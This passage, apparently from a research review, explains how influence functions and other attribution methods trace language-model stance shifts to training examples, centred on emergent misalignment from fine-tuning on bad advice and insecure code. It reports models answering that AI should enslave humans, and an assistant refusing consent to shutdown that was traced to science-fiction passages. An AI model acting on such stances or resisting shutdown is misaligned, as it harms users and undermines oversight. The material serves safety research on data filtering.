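# Which Training Examples Shift a Language Model's Stances Most: Evidence from Data Attribution

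## How a change of stance is traced to training examples

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters, which developers adjust by training the network on example texts. Training gives a model stances as well as facts and skills. A stance is the position a model's answers express on a question where answers can differ, such as a political issue or the treatment of animals. A value is a more general consideration, such as safety or playfulness, that influences a model's answers to subjective questions. Training data attribution refers to any method that scores training examples by how much they contributed to a chosen behaviour of the trained model. When a model's stances shift after training, researchers can use attribution to investigate which examples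 shifted them and whether a few examples caused most of the shift.

Reading the training data is not enough to tell which examples changed a model's stance. The position a text takes is visible, but its effect also depends on what the model would have written anyway and on how other examples change the same parameters. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a study of the openly documented model OLMo 3, describes preference data in which some examples reward refusing a request and others reward going along with one. Nobody can tell from reading both kinds which will have the stronger effect. An influential text can also be about a different subject from the answer it affects. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) looked for the texts that influenced an answer in which an AI assistant refused consent to being shut down. Near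 the top of their list was a story about a man close to death in a desert, which a search for words about machines would not have found.

### Measuring the shift

To attribute a change of stance to training examples, researchers first need to measure the change as a number. They write a fixed set of prompts, sample several answers to each because a model's answers vary from one run to the next, and have a second language model, the judge, grade every answer against written instructions. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, used 44 prompts with 10 answers each. Their judge scored each of the 440 answers from 0 to 9, and they counted anything below 3 as misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, wrote 100 questions and a scoring rubric for each behaviour they studied,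 including political lean. To compare values, *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* used prompts that each force an implicit choice between two values, and turned the outcomes into a ranking. In each design, the shift is the difference between the scores before and after training.

The judge is a weak point. Paulo and colleagues compared theirs with a second judge model and found a correlation of about 0.9, which shows that the two models largely agree but not whether people would agree with them. A score can also reflect something related to what it is meant to measure. In the values study, for example, the rankings of many models correlated strongly with a general readiness to refuse requests.

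A model's stance can shift at several stages of training. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text, then mid-train it on a smaller, selected body. According to Rosser and Lee, OLMo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens, with an emphasis on mathematics, code, instructions and worked reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model on example prompts and answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers, one marked as preferred and one as rejected.

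To save money, many experiments fine-tune with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which leave the original parameters frozen and add a small trainable correction to each weight matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,000 by 4,000 weight matrix, which has 16 million entries, a rank-32 adapter has only 256,000. Paulo and colleagues computed their scores from the adapter alone, so the scores cover only what fine-tuning added, not what the model learned in pretraining.

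### The influence formula

The direct way to measure a training example's effect is to retrain the model without it, but doing this for every example is impractical unless the dataset is small. An influence function estimates the effect of removing an example using a single trained model. Statisticians developed the technique for small models in the 1970s and 1980s, and Koh and Liang applied it to modern neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017).

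Write θ for the parameters, ℓ(m) for the loss on example m, and J for the average loss over all N training examples. The loss measures how badly the model predicts an example. In SFT it is usually the sum, over the tokens of the answer, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives each token. Training looks for the parameters at which J is lowest. Now let example m count slightly more, by an extra weight w. The best parameters then minimise J + wℓ(m), and at a minimum the slope is zero:

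∇J + w∇ℓ(m) = 0

The symbol ∇, the gradient, stands for a list of slopes, one for each parameter. As w grows from zero, the parameters must move in such a way that this equation stays true. Differentiating it with respect to w at w = 0 gives

H · dθ/dw + ∇ℓ(m) = 0, and so dθ/dw = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(m)

H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of J. It describes how quickly the slope of the total loss changes as the parameters move, which is to say how sharply the loss curves. Let φ be the behaviour, written as a number that depends on the parameters. The chain rule then gives the influence of example m on φ:

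dφ/dw = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(m)

A positive result predicts that giving training example m more weight raises φ. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) uses the same sign convention for fine-tuning data. Removing m is equivalent to setting w to −1/N, so the predicted effect of removal is the result multiplied by −1/N.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The term −∇ℓ(m) is the direction in which the parameters would move to fit example m better. Multiplying by H⁻¹ shrinks that move in directions where the loss on the whole dataset curves sharply, and leaves it large where the loss is nearly flat. Koh and Liang call this the "resistance" of the other training points. The term ∇φ lists how much increasing each parameter would raise the behaviour. Multiplying this list by the adjusted move entry by entry and adding the products (the operation marked by ᵀ) gives how much the move would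 change the behaviour.

A judge's score is not a smooth function of the parameters, so ∇φ has to be constructed indirectly. For each question, Paulo and colleagues weighted the gradient of each of the ten sampled answers by that answer's score minus the question's average score. Harmful and harmless answers then count with opposite signs, and whatever all ten have in common, such as being in English or giving advice, largely cancels.

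A model with two parameters shows what H does. Suppose ∇φ = (1, 1), so increasing either parameter raises the behaviour equally, and H = diag(4, 1), so the total loss curves four times as sharply along the first parameter as along the second. Two training examples, A and B, have the following gradients and scores.

| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the loss, ∇ℓ | (−4, 0) | (0, −2) |
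| Score without curvature, −∇φᵀ∇ℓ | 4 | 2 |
| Gradient after rescaling, H⁻¹∇ℓ | (−1, 0) | (0, −2) |
| Score with curvature, −∇φᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ | 1 | 2 |

Example A looks twice as influential as example B when curvature is ignored. Including curvature reverses the ranking, because A's larger gradient is on a parameter that the rest of the data holds in place, while B's is on one that little else constrains.

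Koh and Liang checked the formula against actual retraining. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, they took the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence on one error and retrained without each one in turn. The predicted changes closely matched the actual ones. For a small convolutional network whose training had not converged, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86. They also found that one of the training images that most helped a larger network recognise a fish was a picture of a dog.

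The derivation fits language models much less well, because it assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it, and neither is true of them. As Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) explain in *Under the Influence*, H may then have no usable inverse, the standard repairs change the quantity that the formula estimates, and the effect of leaving out one example varies with the random choices made in each training run. Grosse and colleagues therefore treat the score as a more local estimate of how φ would change if one nudged the finished model towards example m while a penalty kept its outputs and parameters close to where they are. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, accordingly interprets influence as a response to extra weight on a sentence rather than as a direct prediction of retraining without it.

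### Four kinds of scorer

Even where the theory holds, H is too large to write down. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it would have 49 quintillion entries. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) is the approximation that made influence functions practical for large models. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) separate it into steps in *Better Hessians Matter*. It keeps the curvature that comes from the loss and drops the curvature of the network itself. It then treats each layer separately, ignoring interactions between layers. Within a layer, it replaces the curvature table with the product of two much smaller tables, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, that means two tables of a million entries each instead of one with a trillion.

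The product would be exact only if inputs and gradients were statistically independent. The last step, the eigenvalue correction, measures the size of the gradients along each of the product's main directions and uses those sizes instead of the ones the product implies. It does not correct the directions themselves, so any errors in them remain, and it still leaves out interactions between layers.

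The evidence is mixed on how much this accuracy helps. In small networks trained on images of digits, Hong and colleagues found that better approximations of H consistently gave better influence scores. In a language model with 810 million parameters, Grosse and colleagues also found that EK-FAC tracked the local response more closely than plain gradients did. But Paulo and colleagues saw only a slight advantage for EK-FAC once they retrained, and Sindlinger and colleagues left out the eigenvalue correction because in their experience it brought no clear gain.

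Gradient similarity is an alternative that takes less computation. It ignores H and compares each example's gradient directly with the gradient of the behaviour, so it doesn't account for the resistance of all the other examples. Paulo and colleagues also divided by the lengths of the gradients, making the score a cosine. This keeps examples with very large gradients from dominating, but the score no longer reflects how strongly each example changes the parameters. In the two-parameter case above, A and B would both score 0.71.

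A probe doesn't need gradients of the training loss. It is a direction in a model's internal activations (the numbers its layers produce while processing a text) that represents a trait. Rosser and Lee had a model write answers at the two extremes of a rubric, recorded the activations, and fitted a logistic regression to separate the two groups. A training example's score is how far its average activation lies along the fitted direction. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) also used such directions in the influence formula as the behaviour to explain. They timed a probe score at 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, against 1,161 seconds for influence functions. The faster score doesn't measure what the model learns from an example, however. A text can display a trait strongly and still teach the model nothing, because the model would have written much the same text before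 training. Subtracting the activations of the model's own answer to the same prompt partly corrects for this, but raises the time to 142 seconds.

The simplest scorer is another judge model, which uses the rubric to grade how strongly each training example could promote the behaviour. It needs no access to the model being trained, so an example gets the same grade whichever model trains on it.

Rosser and Lee compared these scorers on data in which the harmful examples were known. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Fine-tuning on this mixture causes emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour learned from a narrow set of bad examples. They then used each scorer to choose 6,000 examples to remove, and retrained the model without them.

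| Method of removal | Risky-advice examples among the 6,000 removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activation differences | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Judge model | 5,837 | 0.00% |

The judge performed best, but the task suited it because reckless financial advice is easy to recognise. It would have much less evidence to use if all the examples were equally bad, or if none of them mentioned the stance in question. Activation differences removed fewer of the bad examples than EK-FAC but left half as much misalignment. Unless this is noise between runs, some of the risky advice contributed more to the misalignment than the rest.

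### Why a score needs a retraining test

An attribution score is only a prediction until someone tests it by retraining. A retraining test removes, keeps or changes the top-scored examples, trains again from the same starting point, and compares the result with that of treating random examples the same way. The random group matters because removing any examples means less training. In the comparison above, random removal alone lowered misalignment from 18.72% to 13.94%. Removing examples chosen by EK-FAC lowered it by about a third from the full-dataset level, which is less than two percentage points better than random removal.

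The other difficulty is that two training runs on identical data produce different models, because the adapter's starting values and the order of the examples are random. With only one run per condition, a gap of a few points could be due to chance. Paulo and colleagues trained 12 models for every condition, combining four sets of starting values with three orders.

Other tests follow the same logic. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, planted false facts in training data, removed the ten top-ranked examples for each, and counted how often the retrained model still gave the false answer. Attribution methods did better than the simpler baselines. The linear datamodeling score, as applied in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026), tests the whole ranking rather than only the top. It takes 100 models, each trained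 on a random half of the data, adds up the influence scores in each half, and checks whether the sums put the models in the right order. When retraining takes too much compute, researchers can use unlearning instead. Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo 3, reports that making the model unlearn the most influential documents in the literature category lowered its score on a test of social reasoning more than unlearning random documents from that category did. Drawing the random documents from the same category is a stricter control because it rules out the possibility that unlearning any literature would have had the same effect.

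Plausible attribution scores have failed such checks. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 on 20 harmful and 230 harmless examples, then tried to trace its harmful answers back to training examples. Three gradient-based methods identified a harmful example between 0.1% and 7.3% of the time, while simply comparing activations did so 97.7% of the time. They assumed that the harmful examples were responsible, which is reasonable because fine-tuning on harmless examples alone left the model safe. However, they did not test EK-FAC, so the result is stronger evidence against low-compute estimates than against the influence function formula itself. They also argue that there is a more fundamental problem, because a model's parameters can change without a corresponding change in its behaviour.

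In a cleaner test, Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models with and without the sentences that contain a given fact or grammatical construction, to confirm where the model had learned it. The sentences with the highest attribution scores were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the fact or construction.

### Top score, concentration and cause

A ranking of training examples by score always puts one first, even when no example had much effect. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* illustrates this with a case in which OLMo 3 began to validate a user's psychotic beliefs after DPO. The highest-scoring training pair rewarded compliance, as expected, and the lowest-scoring pair rewarded refusal. The ranking does not explain why the model learned to comply rather than refuse.

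The whole distribution of scores determines how concentrated influence is. Grosse and colleagues, working mainly at the AI company Anthropic, did the first large study of that distribution in 2023. They applied EK-FAC to four pretrained models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters, and scanned at least 10 million passages of pretraining text for most of the analysis.

The passages that most influenced the answer about being shut down differed with model size. For the smallest model, they shared little with the answer except some words. One was about Anglican bishops in the American colonies, where churches had grown used to "existing under their own authority". For the largest model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer pleads with its crew to stay, and the passage about the man in the desert ranked second. Anthropic's own summary, *Tracing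 model outputs to the training data* (2023), adds that the same English passages influenced Korean and Turkish translations of the answer, more strongly in larger models.

In the model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of all positive influence, depending on the answer under study, but no single passage came close to explaining an answer by itself. A score of 1 would mean that one extra copy of a passage multiplies the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. None of the eight plotted answers had a passage that strong, and scores above 0.1 were rare. The top of the distribution followed a power law, in which very large values are rare but never negligible, so this search, which covered only a fraction of the data, probably missed passages with even higher scores.

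The assistant that declined to be shut down had been fine-tuned and was larger than the models the study analyzed. The findings therefore concern what makes a model able to give such an answer, and leave open why the assistant gave it. Grosse and colleagues checked their scores against the local response described above, but did not remove the highest-scoring passages and retrain. The link between science fiction and resistance to shutdown is therefore still a prediction by the standard of the retraining test.

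When many training examples teach the same thing, it is hard to measure how concentrated their influence is. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. When a single document taught a fact, the attribution method EK-FAC found it 70% of the time. When 50 documents taught the same fact in different words, EK-FAC recovered 45% of them, and another method, TRAK, fell from about 90% to under 10%. A stance is like the second case, since many texts can express one attitude. Low scores for individual examples may then mean that influence is spread across many of them, or that the method failed to detect it.

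Ranking training examples by their attribution scores cannot show which properties of an example cause its effect. A top-scored text may be blunt, long, repeated, false and about animals all at once. To find out which property matters, a researcher has to vary one, hold the others fixed, and train the model again.

### Surprising and contested examples

Surprise and contestedness are two common candidates for what makes a training example shift a model's stance. A surprising example is one whose content the model gave a low probability before training on it. A contested example concerns a matter on which people disagree, or has similar examples in the same dataset with opposite labels. An example can have one property without the other. A false statement about the boiling point of water is surprising, but nobody disputes the matter. A standard argument for or against the death penalty is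 contested, but a model trained on thousands of documents containing it is unlikely to give it a low probability.

Tokens that the model predicts poorly tend to have more influence because they produce larger gradients. Yu and colleagues show that the gradient of the usual loss contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the token. This factor is 0.5 for a token with a probability of 0.5, but only 0.01 for one with a probability of 0.99. Koh and Liang had noted the same effect in simpler classifiers, where points with high loss gain influence. When they altered training images to cause errors, ambiguous and mislabelled images were effective targets. One of these contained both a dog and a fish, and it was the image on which the network was least confident. Because such an image is both ambiguous and poorly predicted, the two properties are easily confused.

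Surprise depends on the model's probabilities before training, but an influence function normally uses its probabilities after training. If a statement was surprising at first and the model then learned it well, its p ends close to 1 and its score shrinks towards zero, even though it may have caused the change. Yu and colleagues removed the factor 1 − p and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In their tests on invented facts, the share of correct documents that several methods recovered rose by 35 to 72 percentage points. Some of the low scores for well-learned examples are therefore an artefact of the loss.

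An example with a large gradient can change the model without changing the stance if its gradient is unrelated to the gradient of the behaviour. Consistent with this, Paulo and colleagues found that the loss on an example was a poor guide to how much misalignment it caused. The direction of the gradient matters most for contested examples. Suppose that 100 examples each push a stance up by one unit and 95 similar ones each push it down by one. If the effects add, as influence functions assume, the net shift is 5 units up. Removing 5 examples from the first group would cancel that shift, even though all the examples are equally strong.

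## Wrong advice: which harmful examples do the most damage

When every example in a dataset is harmful, researchers can test whether some matter more than others without having to separate examples that push in opposite directions. Such datasets exist because of research on emergent misalignment. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the original finding, which the team first released in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered only with code that contained a security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also gave harmful answers about 20% of the time to questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original model never gave harmful answers to these questions.

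Training on secure code had no such effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching. Because the code was the same, Betley and colleagues suggest that the model generalises from the intent an answer implies as well as its content.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues extended the result from code to advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of several areas, including health, law and car maintenance. For each question, it also wrote a correct answer, a subtly wrong one and an obviously wrong one. In every area, fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer caused broad misalignment.

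Paulo and colleagues used three of these datasets, containing wrong or unsafe advice about cars, careers and education. From each they took 5,900 examples for training and held back 100. In most of their experiments, they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, starting from the version that had already been through SFT. More than 95% of its answers to the test prompts were acceptable before this fine-tuning, and more than 40% were misaligned afterwards.

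About a third of the 44 test prompts concern the model's outlook, covering its political beliefs, its thoughts on women and men, and what it would do as ruler of the world. The rest are requests for everyday personal advice or for help with something dangerous, such as a pan of burning oil. Misaligned answers were most common in the dangerous situations and less common, but still frequent, on the questions about outlook.

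Two other studies help to explain this. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment spreads more strongly to prompts that share the training data's task, such as giving advice, than to prompts that share its topic. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that the further a test prompt was from the training data in the original model's activations, the less harmful the answers were after training (average rank correlation −0.73). A question about political beliefs is far from a request for career advice, so these datasets shift opinions less than advice.

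### From judge scores to a gradient

The weighting of each sampled answer by its score minus the question's average comes from reinforcement learning, and Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, describe the software that Paulo and colleagues used for it. To see why it works, take one test question, and let φ be the average score of the model's answers to it:

φ = Σ p(a) s(a)

Here p(a) is the probability that the model writes answer a, and s(a) is the judge's score for that answer. Changing the parameters changes the probabilities but not the score of any given text. Since ∇p = p∇log p, the gradient is

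∇φ = Σ p(a) s(a) ∇log p(a)

This gradient is the average of s(a)∇log p(a) over answers that the model writes, so ten sampled answers are enough to estimate it. Because the probabilities always add up to 1, the average of ∇log p(a) is zero, so subtracting the same constant from every score doesn't change the expected gradient. Using the question's average score as the constant makes the estimate less noisy.

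Suppose that six of the ten answers to a question score 8 and four score 1. The average is 5.2, so each good answer gets a weight of +2.8 and each bad one −4.2. These weights produce a direction that makes the good answers more likely and the bad ones less likely. Paulo and colleagues reversed its sign to get the direction of misalignment, which they compared with the training examples. If all ten answers had scored 8, every weight would be zero and the question would contribute nothing. The attribution therefore depends most on questions that the model answers well on some attempts and badly on others.

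Paulo and colleagues used the same 44 prompts to compute the scores and to test the retrained models, which could have made the method look better than it is. To check this, they computed the scores from only 22 prompts, and the ranking predicted misalignment on the full set about equally well. A ranking computed from just one group of prompts also worked on the other groups, though it worked slightly better on its own group. Many of the same examples therefore made the model give dangerous advice and changed its answers about politics, gender and power.

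### Removing a fifth of the data

The main test removed a fifth of the career advice (1,180 examples) and trained 12 new models on the rest. WildGuard, in the last two rows, is a classifier that detects harmful requests and answers. Its scores do not depend on the model under study.

| Examples removed from the career data | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| A random fifth | almost unchanged |
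| The most influential fifth | about 40% |
| The least influential fifth | almost 55% |
| The fifth most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| The fifth least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

The gap between removing the top and removing the bottom of the influence ranking is about 15 percentage points. If all the examples had contributed equally, there would be no gap. The pattern was the same for advice on cars and education. Repeating some of the remaining examples, so that every model received the same number of updates, barely changed the results.

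Oddly, removing the least influential bad advice raises misalignment, even though a model trained only on the bottom 5% of the ranking still gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. The effect of these examples probably depends on the rest of the data. Moderately bad advice makes a well-behaved model worse, but it can reduce misalignment in a model that is learning even worse behavior from other examples. Influence scores reflect the second situation because they come from the finished model, which was at 45% misalignment. Paulo and colleagues note that their method cannot detect such interactions.

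Paulo and colleagues found that training on a random 5% of the data, or 295 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of it. When they selected the 5% in other ways, the misalignment rate ranged from 20% to 60%. Kowal and colleagues, who attributed a trait rather than individual answers, also found that training on the top-ranked 10 to 20% of examples could have a stronger effect than training on a full dataset.

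In the first test by Paulo and colleagues, training on 1% of the data had little effect. But that was only 59 examples, enough for about four updates, all made while the learning rate was still warming up. When they repeated the examples to keep the number of updates constant, the top 1% restored most of the misalignment, while the bottom 1% caused almost none.

A few dozen examples can therefore produce most of the shift, but the shift does not depend on them, since the model still reached about 40% without the most influential fifth. Good data seems to protect a model more than having few bad examples does. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in datasets of 6,000, GPT-4o became misaligned only once about a quarter of the health advice (1,500 examples) was wrong. For code, the share was three quarters. The two studies used different models and graders, so their numbers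 are only roughly comparable.

To test whether the scores were also informative in the middle of the ranking, Paulo and colleagues divided it into tenths and trained separate models on each. Compared with a random tenth, the most influential tenth raised misalignment by about 20 percentage points and the least influential lowered it by about 20. Across the whole ranking, misalignment generally fell as influence fell, though not at every step. This suggests that influence in this dataset is spread unevenly across many examples rather than concentrated in a handful.

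Part of the difference is in how well the model learned the narrow task. About 95% of its answers to career questions were bad after training on the full dataset, compared with slightly below 80% after training on only the least influential fifth. Some low-ranked examples may therefore teach bad career advice less effectively, rather than teaching it without affecting anything else.

The attribution scores are rough. Quirke and colleagues computed the linear datamodeling score from 400 copies of the small model GPT-2, each fine-tuned on a random subset of a dataset. EK-FAC reached an average rank correlation of 0.257, while MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole training run, reached 0.983. Random subsets are hard to rank because they differ little in total influence. The top and bottom fifths of a ranking differ much more, so even a rough score can separate them. If EK-FAC is similarly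 inaccurate on OLMo 3, a better method would probably find a gap wider than 15 points.

### Harmfulness and influence

WildGuard correctly classified all of the bad advice as unsafe, so its labels could not rank the examples. Paulo and colleagues instead ranked them by the probabilities behind those labels. Nobody had calibrated these probabilities for comparing one piece of bad advice with another, and a better measure of harmfulness might have worked better. To give WildGuard an easier task, they repeated the experiment on a mixture of half good and half bad advice.

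WildGuard separated bad examples from good ones almost perfectly on this mixture. Its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, was 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for EK-FAC. But models retrained without the top fifth of EK-FAC's ranking were slightly less misaligned than models retrained without the top fifth of WildGuard's.

Both results can be true because the two tests measure different things. AUC treats all bad examples alike, so a classifier doesn't score higher for ranking the most damaging ones first. The retraining test depends on how much damage the removed examples would have done. Of every 100 examples in the mixture, 50 are bad and the filter removes only 20. All 20 of WildGuard's choices were bad, as were about 19 of EK-FAC's, since 96% of the examples at the ends of its ranking were on the correct side. EK-FAC's bad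 examples therefore need to be only about 5% more damaging on average than WildGuard's to make up for the one good example it removed.

The outcome would change with the number of examples removed. Rosser and Lee removed as many examples as there were harmful ones, which favors methods that find every harmful example, and the judge model did best. A developer who can discard everything suspicious therefore needs a good classifier. Attribution is more useful when there are too many harmful examples to remove.

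### What the influential examples have in common

Paulo and colleagues tested five possible explanations for an example's influence by having a language model grade each example for wrongness, potential for harm, vulnerability of the user, subtlety and confidence. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated with influence, but only moderately. Selecting training data by these grades changed the misalignment rate less than selecting it by influence did.

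The ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked pieces of career advice, which the paper prints in full, illustrate the difference. One of the most influential answers recommends learning outdated languages like COBOL or getting "a certification in typewriting". Another tells someone returning to work after a break to claim to have been undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the least influential suggests that a software engineer with 14 years of experience take a free introductory course, which is poor advice but something a careless adviser might say. Six of the top ten answers contain "only", "solely" or "exclusively", compared with none of the bottom ten. Twenty examples are too few to establish that absolute wording matters, but the pattern fits the correlation with overconfidence.

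This seems to conflict with a result from Wang and colleagues, whose subtly wrong datasets caused slightly more misalignment than the obviously wrong ones. Their grading may explain some of the difference, because it classed satirical or absurd answers as incoherent instead of misaligned, and models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more such answers. Paulo and colleagues prompted their judge to rate only how well an answer agrees with human values, so an absurd and harmful answer can count fully as misaligned.

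The loss on an example barely predicted its effect. Paulo and colleagues ranked the examples by training loss, removed increasing fractions from either end of the ranking, and retrained. The results hardly differed from those of random removal, and the same was true when they ranked by length. If loss is a rough measure of surprise, this is evidence against the idea that the most surprising examples shift a model most. The evidence is not conclusive, because only the loss before training would reflect surprise, and Paulo and colleagues do not say when they measured it. The loss also covers every word in an answer, so an unusual job title can raise it as much as a reckless recommendation.

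Loss is much more informative for whole training runs than for single examples. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuning runs across several models and datasets and found that, in most cases, the lower a model's loss on the narrow training data, the more misaligned it was on other questions. The loss at the end of a run measures how thoroughly the model has learned to give bad advice, whereas the loss on one example measures how hard that example is to predict, whatever it teaches.

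### Models disagree about which examples matter

If influence depended only on the text, every model would rank the examples in roughly the same order. Paulo and colleagues repeated the attribution on ten Qwen and Llama models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, using gradient similarity to save time. All ten became misaligned when trained on the same data, and in each one, removing the most influential fifth of the examples left less misalignment than removing the least influential fifth.

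The rankings differed considerably between models. For car advice, most pairs of models had rank correlations between 0.3 and 0.6. For careers and education, some pairs had negative correlations, meaning that examples ranked high for one model tended to rank low for the other. Two training runs of the same model with different random seeds had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so noise between runs accounts for only a small part of the disagreement.

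Retraining confirmed that the differences matter. When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo 3's training data with another model's scores, the gap between the effects of removing the top-scoring and bottom-scoring fifths was usually smaller than with OLMo 3's own scores, though it rarely disappeared. Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B also did best with their own scores. Scores from a model in the same family had no clear advantage, and scores that transferred well from one model to another did not always transfer well in the other direction.

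Earlier work suggested that models would agree more. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained small and large language models from scratch on ten different bodies of text. The choice of text affected a model with 57 million parameters in much the same way as one with 760 million. But that study compared whole datasets, such as Wikipedia against another source, and its models differed mainly in size. Paulo and colleagues compared individual examples that all teach nearly the same thing, in models whose developers had trained them on different data. What a model already knows could easily determine which of these examples affect it most, so a list of dangerous examples that a developer draws up with one model is only a rough guide for another.

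### Limits of the measurements

All of these results depend on one measure, the share of answers that a single judge model scores below 3. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that much research on misalignment needs stronger evidence before anyone bases safety decisions on it. Paulo and colleagues tried one change that Gupta and colleagues suggest, deleting a sentence from the judge's instructions in which the evaluator expresses worry that the model might be harmful. The scores barely changed, and other thresholds gave the same overall pattern. It is less clear that the judge would agree with human graders. When Li and colleagues had people grade 200 answers from their own misaligned models, the rank correlation with their judge model was only about 0.6.

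A single rate also doesn't show which kind of misalignment has changed. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Models with nearly the same overall rate could differ widely in which behaviours had become worse. The drop from 45% to 40% might therefore come from fewer dangerous answers about medicine while the model's views on gender stayed the same. The judge also wouldn't detect a shift from one ordinary political position to another, because it grades answers only by whether they agree with human values. The experiment therefore shows which examples make a model's outlook more harmful, but not every kind of example that changes its opinions.

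Paulo and colleagues report no convincing hypothesis about which characteristic of the data leads to more misalignment. Wang and colleagues propose that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a persona the model acquired in pretraining. They found a direction in GPT-4o's activations associated with morally questionable characters, and strengthening it made the model misaligned. Brazen advice may have more effect than mediocre advice because it fits such a character better, but nobody has tested this on individual examples.

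The form of the data also matters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for those that most activated similar directions in other models, and found stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice without changing the content, and misalignment fell by about half on average. Ranking the career examples could not have revealed an effect of form, because all 5,900 share one: each is a user's question followed by a few sentences of advice from GPT-4o.

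## Misaligned opinions: attributing a trait instead of a single answer

Paulo and colleagues measured misalignment by averaging a judge's scores over hundreds of answers. Most attribution studies use a simpler measure as φ, the log-probability of a single answer, so the training examples with the highest attribution scores are those that most help the model write those exact words. This works badly for a trait such as hostility, because many of the words in a hostile answer have nothing to do with hostility.

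Irrelevant-looking results appeared early, such as the passage about Anglican bishops that Grosse and colleagues found for their smallest model. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) traced the factual answers of an 8-billion-parameter model with a gradient method and with BM25, a keyword search that gives rare words more weight. BM25 was better at finding passages that state a fact, while the gradient method was better at finding passages that made the model more likely to give the answer after one more training step. A passage that looks irrelevant may therefore be a correct result, because it can influence the answer without stating the fact.

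Sindlinger and colleagues examined the ten most influential Wikipedia sentences for each fact that links two names, such as Paris and France. Of these sentences, 66% mentioned only one of the names, 19% mentioned both, and 22% were fragments without a verb, like "Buenos Aires, October 23." They blame this on dividing each gradient by its length, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight. For grammar, they could correct for shared words by subtracting a training sentence's influence on an ungrammatical version of the test sentence from its influence on the grammatical one. That requires two sentences that differ only in the property under study, whereas a hostile answer and a friendly one usually differ in almost every word.

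### A direction in place of an answer

Kowal and colleagues avoid the problem by changing φ from an answer's log-probability to the strength of a trait in the model's activations while it processes the answer. They call the result concept influence. They represent the trait with a persona vector, a kind of probe that Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes how to extract a persona vector. For the trait "evil", meaning a wish to harm or manipulate people, the model answers the same questions twice, once under an instruction to be evil and once under an instruction to be harmless. A judge model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the intended trait and for coherence, and the researcher discards answers that fall short on either. The vector is the average activation of the remaining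 evil answers at one layer, minus the average for the harmless ones. To test whether the vector affects behaviour or is only correlated with it, the researcher adds it to the activations while the model writes and checks whether the answers become more evil.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted working trait vectors from OLMo 3 after only 0.22% of pretraining. Vectors from early checkpoints still steered the finished chat model, although the earliest pointed in a rather different direction from the final ones (cosine similarity about 0.3). A model therefore has a usable direction for a trait long before anyone fine-tunes it, and a developer can score new training data against that direction before training on it.

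### From influence to a dot product

Let v be the persona vector, and let a(q) be the activation at the chosen layer while the model processes a test question and its answer, q. The behaviour to explain is

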